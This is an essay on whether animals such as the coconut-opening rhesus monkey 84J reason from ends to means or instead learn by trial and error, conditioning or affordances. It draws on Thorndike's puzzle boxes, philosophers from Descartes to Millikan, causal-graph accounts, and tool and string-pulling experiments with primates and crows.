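# Instrumental reasoning and insight: telling means-end inference from trial and error and conditioning

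## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Instrumental reasoning, or means-end reasoning, is bringing about one state of affairs because one recognises that it would help to achieve another. For example, someone who looks for scissors to open a parcel wants them only for that purpose. People do this constantly, but philosophers and comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, have long disputed whether other animals do. The dispute has lasted partly because behaviour that looks like means-end reasoning can also come from an inborn routine, from conditioning, or from a lucky accident that the animal repeats.

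A rhesus monkey on Cayo Santiago, an island in Puerto Rico, shows the difficulty. Coconuts are abundant there, but the monkeys usually can't open them. *Innovative coconut-opening in a semi free-ranging rhesus monkey (Macaca mulatta)* (Comins, Russ and colleagues, 2010) describes one male, 84J, who could. He took coconuts to the concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, or to the rocky ground nearby. He tossed them underhand in two ways, rolling them to move them along and throwing them into the air to crack the shell. He was the only one of the island's roughly 1,000 monkeys to do this. They live in several social groups, according to *When Less Is More*, a study that tested adult males from the same colony.

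This behaviour could have arisen in at least two ways. In one, 84J wanted the food, realised that a hard surface would break the shell, and carried the coconut to the hardest surface he knew. In the other, he was throwing coconuts about, as monkeys might, when one hit concrete and split, and he ate it. That made him slightly more likely to take the next coconut to the concrete, and after enough meals he went there every time. An observer who arrived later would see the same walk and the same throw in either case. Comins and colleagues left room for trial and error, and they also discussed the trick in relation to the general dispositions of rhesus monkeys, so inherited tendencies may also have contributed.

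Unlike a person, 84J cannot report what he was thinking. Even someone with a complete record of what went on in his head would need to know what to look for in it.

Let A be the current state, M the intermediate state that serves as the means, and G the goal state. For 84J, A is having a whole coconut somewhere on the island, M is having that coconut at the dock, and G is having it open. M is worth nothing to him in itself, since a closed coconut is no more edible on concrete than on sand. He reasons instrumentally if he brings about M because he recognises that M would help to bring about G. How much he has to grasp for this to count as recognition is a substantial question of its own. Much purposeful-looking behaviour involves no such M. A mouse that runs from the smell of a cat is responding directly to the smell, and a hungry bird that flies to its store of nuts is acting directly on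 a need.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

The main alternative to reasoning as an explanation has been the stimulus-response association, a learned link by which a situation triggers an action. If that is all 84J has, then holding a coconut triggers the walk to the dock without any thought of food. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, illustrates the idea with a child who lifts the lid of a cookie jar. Suppose that lifting the lid has led to a cookie many times, and that this has only strengthened the link between seeing the jar and lifting the lid. Then the child does not lift the lid in order to get a cookie, and if asked why she lifts it, she should reply that she doesn't know.

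Trial-and-error learning means trying actions and keeping those that happen to succeed. Operant conditioning is a change in how often an animal performs an action, caused by the consequences that have followed it. Both terms could well apply to 84J even if he has more than a stimulus-response association. "Trial and error" describes how he came upon the throw, and "operant conditioning" describes the meals' effect on how often he threw, while a stimulus-response association is a hypothesis about what he has stored as a result. On a more recent view, which Blaisdell sets out, an animal can also link its action with the outcome, so that it acts because it expects that outcome. A monkey could learn by accident that concrete opens coconuts and afterwards use that fact deliberately.

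An affordance is an opportunity for action that an agent perceives directly in an object or scene. A tired walker, for example, sees a low wall as something to sit on. Perhaps 84J, holding a coconut, just sees the dock as a place to throw it. He would then be responding to how the dock looks, without representing that having the coconut at the dock would make a difference to anything else.

Writers use "insight" for two things. Behavioural insight is the sudden appearance of a new, suitable solution without trial and error. The classic example is the chimpanzees that Wolfgang Köhler watched moving boxes to reach bananas. Experienced insight is the feeling of suddenly grasping a solution, often after an impasse and a changed view of the problem. Crediting 84J with behavioural insight would require knowing what he had done with coconuts before his first success. Instrumental reasoning requires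 neither kind of insight. A person can work from end to means over several days, with no sudden realisation, and still act on M because she recognises that it would help achieve G.

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike made the first serious attempt to test by experiment whether animals succeed by reasoning or by chance. Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Animal Intelligence*, judges that Thorndike's publications between 1898 and 1901 established the study of animal learning as a laboratory science. Earlier evidence was largely anecdotal, and Thorndike (1911) was scathing about it in *Animal Intelligence*. He pointed out that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone writing to a scientific magazine, but when one finds its way home from a distance, the story spreads at once.

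He put a hungry cat in a wooden box, typically about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food in sight outside. In most of the boxes, a single act opened the door, such as clawing at a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. He timed the escape, let the cat eat, put it back and timed it again, until it got out promptly on every trial.

Nearly all the cats began by squeezing at the gaps, biting the bars and clawing at whatever they could reach. They kept this up for eight or ten minutes without a break and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop that opened the box. On later trials the useless movements gradually disappeared and the cats pulled the loop sooner. One cat, in a box with the loop at the front, took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60. It took 11 seconds on its tenth trial and 6 or 7 on the last three of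 its 24 trials. Plotted against the number of trials, times like these form a curve that falls gradually and unevenly.

Thorndike treated the shape of the curve as evidence of how the animal learned. If an animal understood what opened the door, it would repeat that act immediately on every later trial, so its curve should fall vertically and stay down. He found some abrupt falls for simple acts, but pointed out that an animal may learn a very simple act from one lucky success, without inference. A sudden and lasting fall for a complicated act would be stronger evidence of inference, but he found none in scores of records.

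Some of Thorndike's individual cases are more persuasive than the general slope of his learning curves. One cat, in a box with a thumb latch, got out six times, once in 50 seconds, and then failed on its last four trials, the final one lasting an hour. He thought weariness and too little reward had worn out its impulse to struggle. But a cat that had understood the latch would not have needed to struggle. Another box had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike opened it whenever the cat happened to lick itself, and cats soon learned to lick themselves as soon as he put them in, even though they could not have worked out any connection between licking and the door.

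He used the thumb latch experiment to argue against the naturalist George Romanes, who had credited cats with reasoning because they were reported to open latched doors. Of the eight cats he tried in the latch box, three learned to go straight for the latch after succeeding by accident. If three cats in eight can do that, he argued, then three in a thousand may well learn to open gates in the same way. The same argument applies to 84J, the only one among a thousand monkeys to open coconuts. His being the only one could be a sign of unusual intelligence, but it would also be expected if the trick depended on a rare accident.

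The curves are somewhat weaker evidence than he thought. In one box the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it, so the cat could not work out what the loop did before pulling it. A gradual curve from such a box is good evidence of how the cat learned to escape that box, but poor evidence of what cats can do when they can see the parts that matter. Escape time also depends on both knowing what to do and doing it well, so a cat might know that it had to pull the loop and still get faster with practice. However, some of his boxes did have the working part in plain sight, such as the wooden button, and the cats went about those in the same frantic way.

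Thorndike drew the law of effect from results of this kind. Under this law, an animal's responses to a situation become more firmly connected with it, and so more likely when it recurs, if satisfaction closely follows them, and less firmly connected and less likely if discomfort does. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He defined a satisfying state as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep, so one can apply the law without first finding out how the animal feels.

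The delay between an action and its reward also matters. He suggested imagining four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn the first fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last. This complicates the trial-and-error history of 84J a little, because 84J has to carry the coconut before he can throw it, and the food comes only after the throw. Something has to link the carrying to the meal, though it need not be reasoning.

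Under the law of effect, an animal can learn an act without connecting it with its result. As Blaisdell describes the theory, the outcome strengthens the link between situation and response but is not part of what the animal learns. In terms of the letters, the cat has a connection from A to the movement that produces M, but none from M to G. Behaviourists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain acquired behaviour without mentioning wants or expectations, kept this role for outcomes. Thorndike held that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise by which repetition strengthens a connection, accounts for all learning, and that human inference is not an additional force that can create connections by itself.

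### Why the distinction has mattered

René Descartes would have rejected that last claim. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637) he proposed two tests for telling a human being from a machine built to look like one. The first, in the excerpts in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, is whether it can put words or other signs together to declare its thoughts to others, which he held a machine could never do. The second is breadth. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it had been acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Each part needs a special arrangement for each action, whereas reason, in the translation quoted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion". He thought no machine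 could in practice have enough parts to cope with everything life presents. He applied both tests to animals and concluded that they have no reason at all.

By the second test, 84J's trick with the coconuts is almost no evidence of reason, because a single impressive trick is what a special arrangement would produce. Descartes would want to see 84J solve a long run of unrelated problems. That demand is fair if the question is whether monkeys have reason in general. But the definition of instrumental reasoning does not require breadth, and an animal might recognise means to ends in a few situations and not in others.

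In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that the existence of reason depends on the freedom to criticise it. Only a being that can question whether its beliefs and desires are well founded can take responsibility for them. Animals respond to a world and a set of needs that they find already given, so on this view they lack the standing of rational agents, both morally and intellectually. The dispute is heated mostly because that standing is at stake. Still, it is not obvious that using a means requires self-criticism. Someone who fetches scissors seldom examines her reasons first, and it would be odd to say that she was not reasoning until she did.

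David Hume took the other side in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He observed that animals learn from experience to infer facts beyond what they currently sense, and that trainers rely on this to teach them actions quite contrary to their instincts. He argued that neither animals nor ordinary people make these inferences by using general causal laws, since discovering such laws might be hard even for a philosophical genius. He thought both rely on custom, meaning that after often encountering one thing followed by another, they expect the second when they encounter the first.

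Hume and Thorndike each explain human and animal learning by the same principles, and each uses association to explain what others attribute to reason. They differ on whether the monkey, 84J, expects anything. For Hume, custom produces an expectation, so an animal that has seen shells break on concrete expects the next one to break there too. Thorndike's law of effect attributes no expectation to 84J, only a stronger impulse to go to the dock. If Hume is right, 84J may have a connection from M to G after all, and the remaining question is whether an expectation formed by custom is enough for him to recognise M as a means.

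## What must an agent grasp to reason from ends to means?

If Hume is right, 84J expects the next shell to break on the concrete. But he might just expect food whenever he stands on the dock with a coconut, as a dog does when it hears the tin opener, without connecting the dock with the breaking of the shell. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, requires more than an expectation. The animal must grasp that an intermediate step is appropriate because it contributes centrally to reaching the goal. The main difficulty is saying what "grasp" means. In 2017, Shupe and a co-author tried to define it through a set of conditions that require neither language nor reflection on one's own reasons.

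### Opening a package with a paper clip

A woman at work wants to use her new headphones, which are sealed in hard plastic. She could borrow a colleague's scissors, but that would mean a long conversation. Her keys might be sharp enough if she could grip the corner of the package. Then she sees a paper clip and wonders whether the wire would pierce the plastic if she unfolded it. She unfolds it and pushes it against the plastic. Here A is a sealed package with a folded clip beside it, M is holding a straight piece of wire, and G is having the package open.

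She does not want the straight wire for itself. This condition excludes acting directly on a need, as when a hungry animal eats what is in front of it. It also excludes what psychologists call secondary reinforcement. Papineau, in *Human Minds*, describes an animal that always passes a certain landmark on its way to food. In time it comes to want to pass the landmark, and passing it can then reward other behaviour even when no food follows, until the effect wears off. If the dock has become such a place for 84J, he may carry coconuts there because he likes being there.

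Taken strictly, though, the condition is too strong. Papineau's *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) begins with his plan to walk to a barber in Camden Town, because the tube will be crowded and the day is nice. He will presumably enjoy the walk, but it is still his means of getting to the barber. The agent must bring about M for the sake of G, but it can also like M for other reasons. The evidence is just clearer when the animal has no other reason to want M.

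No straight wire exists when the woman first thinks of one. She has to represent it without mistaking it for something real and without yet intending to make it, since she may decide on the keys instead. So she has to represent M as merely possible. This requirement excludes responses to affordances, in which the agent acts on an opportunity it perceives. It also excludes a bird that pulls up a string with food on the end because it sees the string as part of the food. Such a bird pulls at what it wants without representing any intermediate state.

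She must also bring about M because she takes it to be connected with G. A colleague who unfolds paper clips when he is nervous might unfold one, poke idly at the package, and break through the plastic. He would have gone from A to M to G as she did, but by accident. The two might look the same on film, because the condition concerns why the agent brought about M.

The representation must also be non-egocentric. A satellite navigator's driver's view shows what lies ahead of the car. An aerial map also shows how far the nest is from the pond, which a bird may need to know when it is at neither. An agent can be similarly egocentric about causes if it represents only what its own actions have led to and what it could do right now. Papineau repeats a third-hand anecdote about a troop of monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where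 they burst, and the monkeys ate the flesh. The monkeys never seemed to learn from this that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves, even after one of them somehow picked up the trick. Papineau offers the story only as an illustration, but if it is true, the monkeys could have connected the fire with food without grasping what fire does to a coconut, regardless of who puts it there.

Some philosophers make the agent's own past central to judging means. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, describe an agent who generalises from the occasions on which she has tried a kind of action and uses the result to decide what to do now. They leave advice, education and theoretical knowledge for future work, though they note that these matter for explaining how people use instruments that nobody has used before. The woman with the clip may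 be using such an instrument. But where a belief came from is a separate question from what it is about. A child who breaks a window with a ball learns from her own action, and what she learns may well be a fact about balls and windows. The non-egocentric condition concerns what the agent represents, so learning from one's own experience does not violate it.

Finally, her action has to be sensitive to information about the links between A, M and G. If a colleague tells her that the plastic is the reinforced kind, or the wire buckles at the first push, she puts the wire down. This condition is meant to exclude an agent that would carry on regardless, but as it stands it excludes too little. Suppose someone covers the dock with thick rubber. Under Thorndike's law of effect, a monkey with only a stimulus-response link would also stop going there after enough failed throws. A monkey that understood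 why the dock worked could stop as soon as he saw or felt the rubber, before throwing anything. The condition needs to say that new information can change the action without a new series of failures.

### What it is for M to make a difference

The conditions lean heavily on the idea that M is a difference-maker for G. The philosopher James Woodward explains causes in terms of interventions, and in that spirit the claim can take the form of an inequality between two probabilities, with the current state A the same on both sides:

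P(G | do(M)) > P(G | do(not-M))

The left side is the probability of G if someone intervenes to produce M, and the right side is the probability of G if someone intervenes to prevent M. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets M from outside and overrides whatever would normally have determined it. Observing M is different, because the observation may also be evidence of what caused M.

A made-up case shows how much the probability of an outcome given an observation can differ from its probability given an intervention. A second monkey notices that every coconut at the dock is open and every coconut elsewhere is whole. One explanation is that coconuts break when a monkey throws them on concrete. Another is that concrete does nothing to them, and that 84J finds one coconut in ten, bites it open on the spot and carries it to the dock to eat. Under either explanation, the probability that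 a coconut is open is 1 given that it is at the dock and 0 given that it is elsewhere. Now the second monkey picks a coconut at random, takes it to the dock and throws it. If the first explanation is right, this raises the probability that the coconut is open from 0 to 1. If the second is right, the probability is 0.1 whether she takes it to the dock or keeps it away, because that is the chance that 84J had already bitten it open. Her observations fit both explanations, but taking a coconut to the dock is a means of opening it only if the first is right.

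Van Berkel and colleagues use a related test, in which a set of actions contributes causally to an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without those actions. They started from the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright but found his version too strong. It requires that the agent can ensure a state comes about by acting and ensure that it doesn't by refraining. Real agents seldom have that much control, because other people are acting too and nature interferes. The inequality is weaker, since it requires only that the wire improve the chances of getting the package open.

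The formula works poorly when an agent has another way to reach the goal. 84J also uses the rocky ground nearby, so if someone fenced off the dock, he would probably go to the rocks and eat just as well. Preventing M would then hardly lower the probability of G, so by the formula the dock would make almost no difference. The same is true of the paper clip as long as the woman has her keys and a colleague with scissors. The usual remedy is to hold the other routes fixed, comparing taking the coconut to the dock with neither taking it there nor trying anything else. Both the dock and the rocks then make a difference.

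The woman needs only to represent the package's opening as depending on the wire. She doesn't have to work out either probability. If the plastic turns out to be too thick, the inequality was false, but she still reasoned instrumentally, from a false belief.

### Does the link have to be put into words?

The most common argument that only humans can reason instrumentally is that only language can represent the link between M and G in the right way. Papineau's version is about combining two pieces of information. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when they threaten it. If a predator appears when it has no apples to hand, the primate in a sense has all the information it needs, since its behaviour embodies the facts that shaking trees yields apples and that throwing apples drives off predators. But it shakes trees only when it is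 hungry, so it won't shake one to get apples to throw at the predator, as a person would immediately think to do.

In 2001 Papineau held that means-end reasoning requires "explicit general information", by which he seems to have meant information in a system that can combine general facts to produce new ones. He was attracted to the idea that this system evolved with language, but allowed that our ancestors might have played out scenes in the mind's eye instead.

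One reply is that the information need not be very general. A causal law covering paper clips and packaging would have to specify the stiffness of the wire, the thickness of the plastic, the angle and the force, and nobody who opens a package this way knows such a law. The woman needs only to grasp that this wire would make a difference to this package. So she doesn't need to know a causal law, but she may still need some general knowledge. If she has never done this before, her belief about the wire presumably comes from what she knows about sharp points and thin sheets.

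Papineau himself replied to the demand for explicitness. Suppose the primate has so often eaten after getting apples that it now wants apples for their own sake, and shakes trees whenever it wants them. If the sight of a predator also makes it want apples, it will shake the tree when a predator threatens it. Two dispositions have combined into a third, with the same result as a valid inference. Papineau concluded that an animal can make inferences without anything like sentences in its head.

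He seems to be right that inference doesn't need sentences, but the example is weaker evidence about instrumental reasoning. The primate now wants apples for their own sake, and it could shake the tree without representing them as something that would help against the predator. So it may have drawn the practical conclusion without recognising a means, and the example leaves open whether recognising one requires sentences.

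Michael Devitt, in *Ignorance of Language*, argues from logic that thought is linguistic. We understand inference as a matter of form. Anyone who accepts "if p then q" and "p" may conclude "q", whatever p and q are about, because the rule applies to the structure of the sentences. For thoughts without a linguistic form, he says, "we have no theory at all" of how such steps would work. This is a serious challenge, since an agent that moves from wanting G to producing M has to do so because of how its thoughts fit together, and we would like to know how they fit.

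Causal graphs provide a fairly direct answer. A causal graph has a point for each state of affairs and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. With probabilities attached, it becomes a Bayes net. To predict an intervention's effect, one deletes every arrow into the state that the agent sets, then calculates the rest as before. If concrete breaks coconuts, an arrow runs from "at the dock" to "open", and it remains after the deletion. If 84J bites them open first, arrows run from "84J found it" to both "at the dock" and "open". Deleting the arrow into "at the dock" then leaves nothing connecting the dock with the opening, which is why the probability stays at 0.1. The procedure is as formal as a syllogism, because it depends only on the arrows and the probabilities, whatever the subject matter.

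So there is a theory of formal inference that does not use sentences, and Devitt's claim is false as it stands. This does not show that any animal reasons this way, although some experiments suggest that rats infer what to do from causes they have only observed. A defender of Devitt could reply that a graph is a kind of language, since it has parts and rules for operating on them. That may be right, but having a language in this sense has nothing to do with being able to speak one, so the argument would no longer give any reason to exclude monkeys.

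José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), takes a more moderate position. He accepts that animals without language think, and he allows them a primitive kind of reasoning based on causal regularities, but he denies them logical reasoning proper. That involves thinking about how one thought bears on another, and he holds that we can attend to a thought only by putting it into words. This is plausible for someone checking an argument, but much less plausible for the woman with the clip, who is thinking about wire and plastic and not about her thoughts. Bermúdez may therefore have identified a real difference between people and animals that does not rule out instrumental reasoning in animals. *Explaining without language* makes a similar point about someone who has worked out how a box opens. The fact that she can put her explanation into words is no reason to think that she had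 no explanation until she did.

There is also an old argument that reasoning cannot consist entirely of explicit sentences. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise, that these three are enough, and so on forever. At some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. Similarly, the woman may believe that a straight wire would pierce the plastic and that she wants the plastic pierced, but accepting another sentence will not by itself make her unfold the clip.

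Carroll's regress shows that every reasoner, even one with language, relies on some transitions that it does not state. Such a transition can still be a good one if it reliably leads from truths to truths, so not everything in an inference has to be explicit. But Papineau needed only the more modest demand in 2001, that something be explicit, and the regress does not answer it. The causal graph is the better reply to that demand, because it represents the link between M and G and can combine it with other links. If the primate had a graph in which shaking led to apples and apples led to the predator's retreat, it could work back from the retreat to the shaking without having to want apples for their own sake.

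### Are animals tied to what they perceive?

Ruth Millikan's objection concerns the kind of representation animals have, and it would stand even if they could do without words. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) gave that name to representations that describe and direct at the same time. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. An animal whose representations are all like this perceives food-to-eat and predator-to-avoid. It has no beliefs that are neutral about what to do and no desires that are neutral about how things are. It is hard to see where M could fit among such representations. The straight wire is not a fact to report, nor is it an instruction until the woman has made up her mind. Millikan later argued that other animals, however complex their cognition, solve only problems they meet in perception, choosing among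 possibilities that they perceive or know to lie just beyond what they perceive.

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Andrew Whiten offer a way to fit M in. Their "Mental Evolution and Development" (2001) builds on Josef Perner's distinction between three kinds of representation. A primary representation shows how things are now. A secondary representation is decoupled from the present, so the animal can hold in mind a situation that isn't actual alongside the one that is. A metarepresentation represents a representation as such, as when someone thinks about another person's false belief. An instrumental reasoner needs secondary representations but not metarepresentations. It holds G and A in mind together and works back from G to A, entertaining M on the way. Its thought doesn't need a word like "possibly", because entertaining M is already a different attitude from believing or wanting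 it.

This answers the objection about where M could fit, since it describes a state that is neither a report nor a command. Experiments would have to show whether a given species has such states. 84J doesn't refute Millikan's claim about perception. Even if he picks up a coconut out of sight of the dock, the dock is a familiar place, and going there may count as a known extension of what he perceives. Her claim also allows that an animal that solved only the problems in front of it could solve some of them by recognising a means. More recently, in *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan (2025) wrote that she would have to rethink whether animals are rational. She is no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought, which represents how things are, requires language before or alongside it, though she thinks language helps enormously.

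An animal might also entertain M through simulation, by running its perceptual and motor systems offline in a kind of trial and error in thought. Papineau has a good objection to making this the basic source of new means. He argues that imagining something is like seeing it faintly. If a monkey can watch a coconut burst in the fire and still not learn to put one there, a faint inner picture of the same event is unlikely to teach it. The objection is weaker if the animal also uses a causal graph, or something similar, to work out what would follow from the change it imagines, because the graph supplies causal information that imagery alone lacks. So simulation explains how an animal might try out an M in its head, but not, on its own, how the animal knows that M would make a difference.

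Christine Korsgaard's case against animal reasoning goes back to Kant. In "The Activity of Reason" (2009), she describes a teleological conception of the world, in which things are already sorted by what the creature wants and fears. Self-consciousness destroys this conception in humans, who then have to build a new one by asking what they really have reason to do. An animal that never asks this question may go after the right things in the right order, but it does not take its goal as a reason for anything. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* draws a similar distinction between an agent who cares only about the outcome and one who is aware of his reasons as reasons. This awareness is part of what makes the second agent act, much as an honest person's care for integrity shows in how she pursues her other goals.

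Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, replies that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts for them. What it perceives makes some action reasonable given what it intends, rather than triggering a fixed response. It can fail, try again, and try different means to the same end. This is a persuasive account of having reasons, but it does not quite establish recognition, since Thorndike's cats also tried one thing after another while wanting the same thing.

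An agent can fall between Hurley's animal and Kant's self-critic if it keeps track of how good its information is without thinking about its own beliefs as beliefs. Smith, Shields and Washburn, in "The Comparative Psychology of Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition" (2003), discuss dolphins and rhesus monkeys that opted out of a discrimination task when they were becoming unreliable at it, and took an easier task with a smaller reward. Korsgaard has much more than this in mind, but she is asking what makes a creature responsible for its reasons, and a creature could represent M as making a difference to G without being responsible in that way. Her view gives grounds for denying that 84J is a rational agent in Kant's sense, but little ground for denying that he knows what the dock is for.

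O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, ties means to reasons more tightly and argues that one cannot settle what counts as a means without considering how the agent understands the end as good. If the headphones are a present, stabbing the package with a wire would open it but would hardly be a means to what the woman wants. However, if G is stated more fully, as having the package open and presentable, the difference-making formula gives the right answer without mentioning the good. A defender of O'Connell could ask how anyone is to know which fuller goal to state without knowing why she wants the package open. That is a fair question about a present, but it is hard to see what a fuller description would need to add for a hungry monkey with a coconut.

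### Does it take a flash of insight?

Papineau, Devitt and Korsgaard do not require sudden insight. Papineau wanted explicit information, Devitt a formal structure and Korsgaard self-reflection, and an agent could meet any of these demands slowly. The closest requirement is novelty, though an agent can come to a new means gradually. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, Papineau (2001) claimed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before, whereas people can learn a new means by observation. He later gave up this claim, partly because Japanese quail copy another quail's action only if they have seen it rewarded.

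Shupe gives an example of recognition without the experience of insight. A tall man who has hurt his back now walks with a stoop and a cane, and can no longer reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. He thinks he will need something to stand on, considers what would serve, fetches a chair, climbs up and knocks the box down with his cane. He has never done this before. He fetches the chair because he sees that it will help him reach the box. But he is never stuck, his view of the problem does not change, and he has no "aha" moment.

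His solution might still count as behavioural insight, since it was new and he did not reach it by trying things out. But instrumental reasoning does not require behavioural insight either. Suppose the nervous colleague remembers what happened with the paper clip. A month later he needs to open a package of his own, so he looks for a clip, unfolds it and pushes it through the plastic. He found the method by accident, and his use of it now is neither new nor sudden. Even so, he unfolds the clip because he recognises that the wire will help him open the package.

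## Can simpler processes produce the same behaviour?

Unlike the colleague, who can say why he unfolds the clip, 84J can't explain what he does with coconuts, so to credit him with the same recognition we have to show that no simpler process explains his behaviour. An innate routine, a response to an affordance, trial and error guided by feedback, or chaining could each take an animal from A through M to G without the animal representing M as making any difference to G. Each process should also fail under some change that a reasoner would handle, and experimenters have looked for such failures in several species.

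### Innate routines

When a greylag goose on her nest sees an egg lying outside it, she stretches her neck over the egg, puts the underside of her bill behind it and rolls it back in. In 1938 the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that if the egg disappears halfway, the goose keeps drawing her bill back to the nest but stops making the small sideways movements that keep a wobbling egg on course. So the sideways movements depend on contact with the egg, but the pull towards the nest runs to the end once it has begun.

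The sight of an egg, or of something roughly like one, near the nest triggers the goose's pull. She has to represent where the object is, but she needn't represent that pulling it would return it to safety. Natural selection explains why the pull usually has a good result, since geese that retrieved their eggs presumably left more descendants.

One empty pull is fairly weak evidence that the goose doesn't understand what the pull is for, because people also overshoot when they lift a carton that turns out to be empty. It would be stronger evidence if the goose kept making the same pull even though an experimenter took the egg away every time. An animal that understood the purpose of the pull should eventually give up or try something else.

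This explanation fits 84J badly. An inherited routine should appear in many monkeys of the same species, but he was the only one on the island to open coconuts. He may have inherited a tendency to throw things, but that alone wouldn't explain why he threw coconuts at concrete.

### Affordances

Bermúdez thinks animals can often choose sensibly with no reasoning at all, not even the primitive kind he allows them. On his view, an animal can perceive that an action would be useful without inferring its result. For example, a mouse can see a gap under a door as something to squeeze through. The chance of getting through is part of how the gap looks to the mouse, so it doesn't first work out that pushing into the gap would put it on the other side. It might even see two opportunities at once and take the more attractive one without comparing what each would lead to.

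In this process, an animal acts because it sees an opportunity and represents what it could do with the object in front of it. That can be enough to pick the right tool. In 1997 the psychologist Marc Hauser offered cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, a choice between two canes for pulling in food. They preferred a cane whose crook already lay around the food, so that a straight pull would bring it within reach. Their choices depended on a cane's size and shape but not on its colour or texture. Hauser concluded that they grasped at least some of the causal relations in using the tool. But a tamarin that simply saw one cane as good for pulling would have made the same choices.

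Cummins-Sebree and Fragaszy, in *Choosing and Using Tools* (2005), repeated his procedure with six tufted capuchins. The capuchins also preferred a cane that was already in position, choosing it on 31 of the 36 occasions when they first saw a given pair with only one cane in position. Tamarins that chose a cane lying the wrong way never tried to move it into position, but capuchins tried to on 66% of such trials in one experiment and 80% in the next. The share of those attempts that got them the food rose from 20% to 46%.

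Cummins-Sebree and Fragaszy attribute the difference to how the animals forage. Tamarins pick fruit and take insects off leaves without rearranging anything. Capuchins pull food out of husks and wood and bang hard items open. An animal learns what it can do with objects by handling them, so capuchins discover that they can turn a cane, whereas tamarins treat its position as fixed. The size of the canes may also have mattered. Capuchins weigh about eight times as much as tamarins, and their canes were proportionally shorter and probably lighter, so Hauser's tamarins may have found theirs too awkward to turn.

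The tamarins' choices give little reason to credit them with reasoning, but the capuchins are harder to interpret. A cane with its crook behind the food counts as an M because it is worth nothing to the monkey except as a way of getting the food. A capuchin that turns the cane into this position creates an opportunity to get the food. Someone who favours affordances can reply that the cane also looked turnable, and that the monkeys turned it first and noticed afterwards that they could now pull it. Their behaviour partly supports this, since they sometimes moved canes that were already in position, and they first succeeded with a cane they had repositioned only on their fourth to tenth attempt. Still, they moved badly placed canes far more often than well-placed ones, so they were responding to where the food lay.

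A better test would make the animal prepare an opportunity that it can't yet see. If the food were in another room and a monkey turned its cane the right way before carrying it there, affordances alone could hardly explain the behaviour, unless someone had rewarded the monkey for it before. The coconut trick is a little like this when 84J sets off out of sight of the dock, but he could have learned to go there with a coconut in some other way.

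### Trial and error guided by feedback

An experimenter hangs meat from a perch on a long string. A bird reaches down, pulls up a length of string, steps on it to hold it, and repeats this until it can reach the meat. Crows and parrots that have never faced the problem sometimes solve it within seconds, which seems too fast for trial and error. Several researchers have suggested that the birds first imagine what pulling and stepping would achieve.

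A bird pulling up meat on a string can see the effect of each movement, whereas Thorndike's cats got no such feedback until the door opened. Each pull brings the meat closer, and stepping on the string holds it there. If the sight of approaching meat is itself rewarding, the bird will repeat whatever it has just done, and could solve the task by trial and error in a few seconds. On this explanation, the bird represents its last movement and the change it saw, but needs no idea of how the string connects the two.

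Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, tested this with twelve wild New Caledonian crows by making the meat hard to see. They hung the meat on a string through a 3 cm hole in a plywood board. A crow could see the meat only from directly above the hole, and from there the meat moved straight towards its eye, so changes in distance were hard to judge. If the crows had worked out beforehand what pulling and stepping on the string would do, the restricted view should have made little difference.

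Four of the crows first had ten trials with an ordinary string. Three got the meat on their first trial and the fourth on its second. With the board in place, all four eventually succeeded, but on average they got the meat on only 5.5 of ten trials. Counting from the first time they pulled and stepped, they made ten times as many errors as before. The share of pulls followed by a step fell from about 96% to 56%. They went wrong on 63% of attempts when they hadn't looked down the hole first, and on 9% when they had.

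Four other crows had never pulled up food before they were tested on the board. One of them, Angel, first got the meat on her fifth trial, after 40 pulls on that trial alone, and then improved gradually. The other three never got it. One of these pulled the string 188 times without stepping on it. The last four crows were equally inexperienced, but a mirror beside the board gave them a side view of the meat rising. Two of them succeeded, making about as few errors as the crows that had practised on the ordinary string.

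A drop in skill doesn't by itself show that the birds lacked understanding, since a person who knows how to thread a needle also fumbles in poor light. The kind of error is more informative. In nearly a third of their errors, the practised crows pulled once, stepped on the string, and then stopped, even though they had pulled up meat this way many times. Someone who understood the string would have kept pulling, knowing that the meat had risen whether or not it looked closer.

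All four practised crows got worse, but in a sample that small even a perfectly consistent change has a probability of 1/16 (0.0625) of arising by chance in the one-sided test that Taylor and colleagues used. The mirror result rests on two successful birds, and Taylor and colleagues said it was not conclusive. They also gave all twelve crows a choice between crossed strings, where the string tied directly above the meat led to a rock. The crows chose correctly on 33% to 55% of trials, depending on the strings' colours and patterns. Guessing would give 50%, so they seem to have had little idea that the connection between string and meat mattered.

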